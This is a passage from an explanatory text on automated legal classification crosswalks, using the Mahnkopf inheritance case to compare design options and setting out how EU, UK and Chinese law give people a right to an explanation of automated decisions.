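- **Name the governing law.** "German inheritance law applies" would stop the official from using Swedish shares. The record should also give the date, since de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that a correct legal answer depends on which rule was in force at the time, not on how similar the texts are. This option can't replace characterisation, because the system has to classify the quarter before it can name the law that governs it.
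- **Map separately for each purpose.** The quarter counts as inheritance for the certificate. For German inheritance tax, however, the law exempts the amount that the widow could have claimed as her share of the couple's gains. Using the certificate's label for tax could make her pay too much.
- **Refuse to make one global table.** A worldwide row that classified every extra share for a spouse as inheritance would suit Mrs Mahnkopf but would have cost the Maltese widow her quarter. A table limited to EU certificates avoids this. The drawback is the amount of work, since separate tables for 20 countries and three purposes would mean 570 tables.
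- **Pass the case to an official.** This was the right choice while the law was unsettled, but Mrs Mahnkopf applied in June 2016 and the EU court ruled in March 2018. Sending every similar case to a court after that would delay other widows for no good reason.

For a case like hers today, the system could use the first three options together and refer only cases that the ruling doesn't clearly cover. The official who receives such a case also needs a rule for doubtful ones, like the one the Lisbon Convention provides for foreign degrees. Without a rule, the official would be making the value judgment instead of the model.

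### Duties to explain automated decisions

People who lose money or rights because of a crosswalk may be entitled to an explanation, but their rights depend on where they are.

| Legal system | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
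| Britain, data protection law as amended in 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | Automated decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | An explanation, and the right to refuse a decision made only by automated means |

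These rights overlap but differ. The EU generally prohibits the decisions in the first row unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, and even then it usually requires human review on request. Britain now allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. In China, the person has to object. A company that mapped all three to "right to human review" would misstate at least one of them.

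The EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles used, in terms an ordinary person could understand. Providing a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. The case didn't involve a crosswalk, but if one determines what someone's foreign record counts as, an explanation that leaves it out would omit an important part of the procedure.

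An official's approval of the result doesn't necessarily remove the duty. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the same court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a code that officials almost always accept. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, even if a person made the final choice. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems, so anyone relying on this right needs to check which dates apply.

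Police and prosecutors in the EU follow a separate directive, whose right of access doesn't mention the logic of automated decisions. Someone facing extradition because a program matched two offences could therefore have a weaker right to know how the program reached its result than a customer automatically refused a phone contract.

Mrs Mahnkopf would have needed to know that a program treated the extra quarter as matrimonial property, and that treating it as inheritance would raise her recorded share from a quarter to a half. A list of the personal data the program used wouldn't have helped her much, because nobody disputed her marriage or her husband's death.
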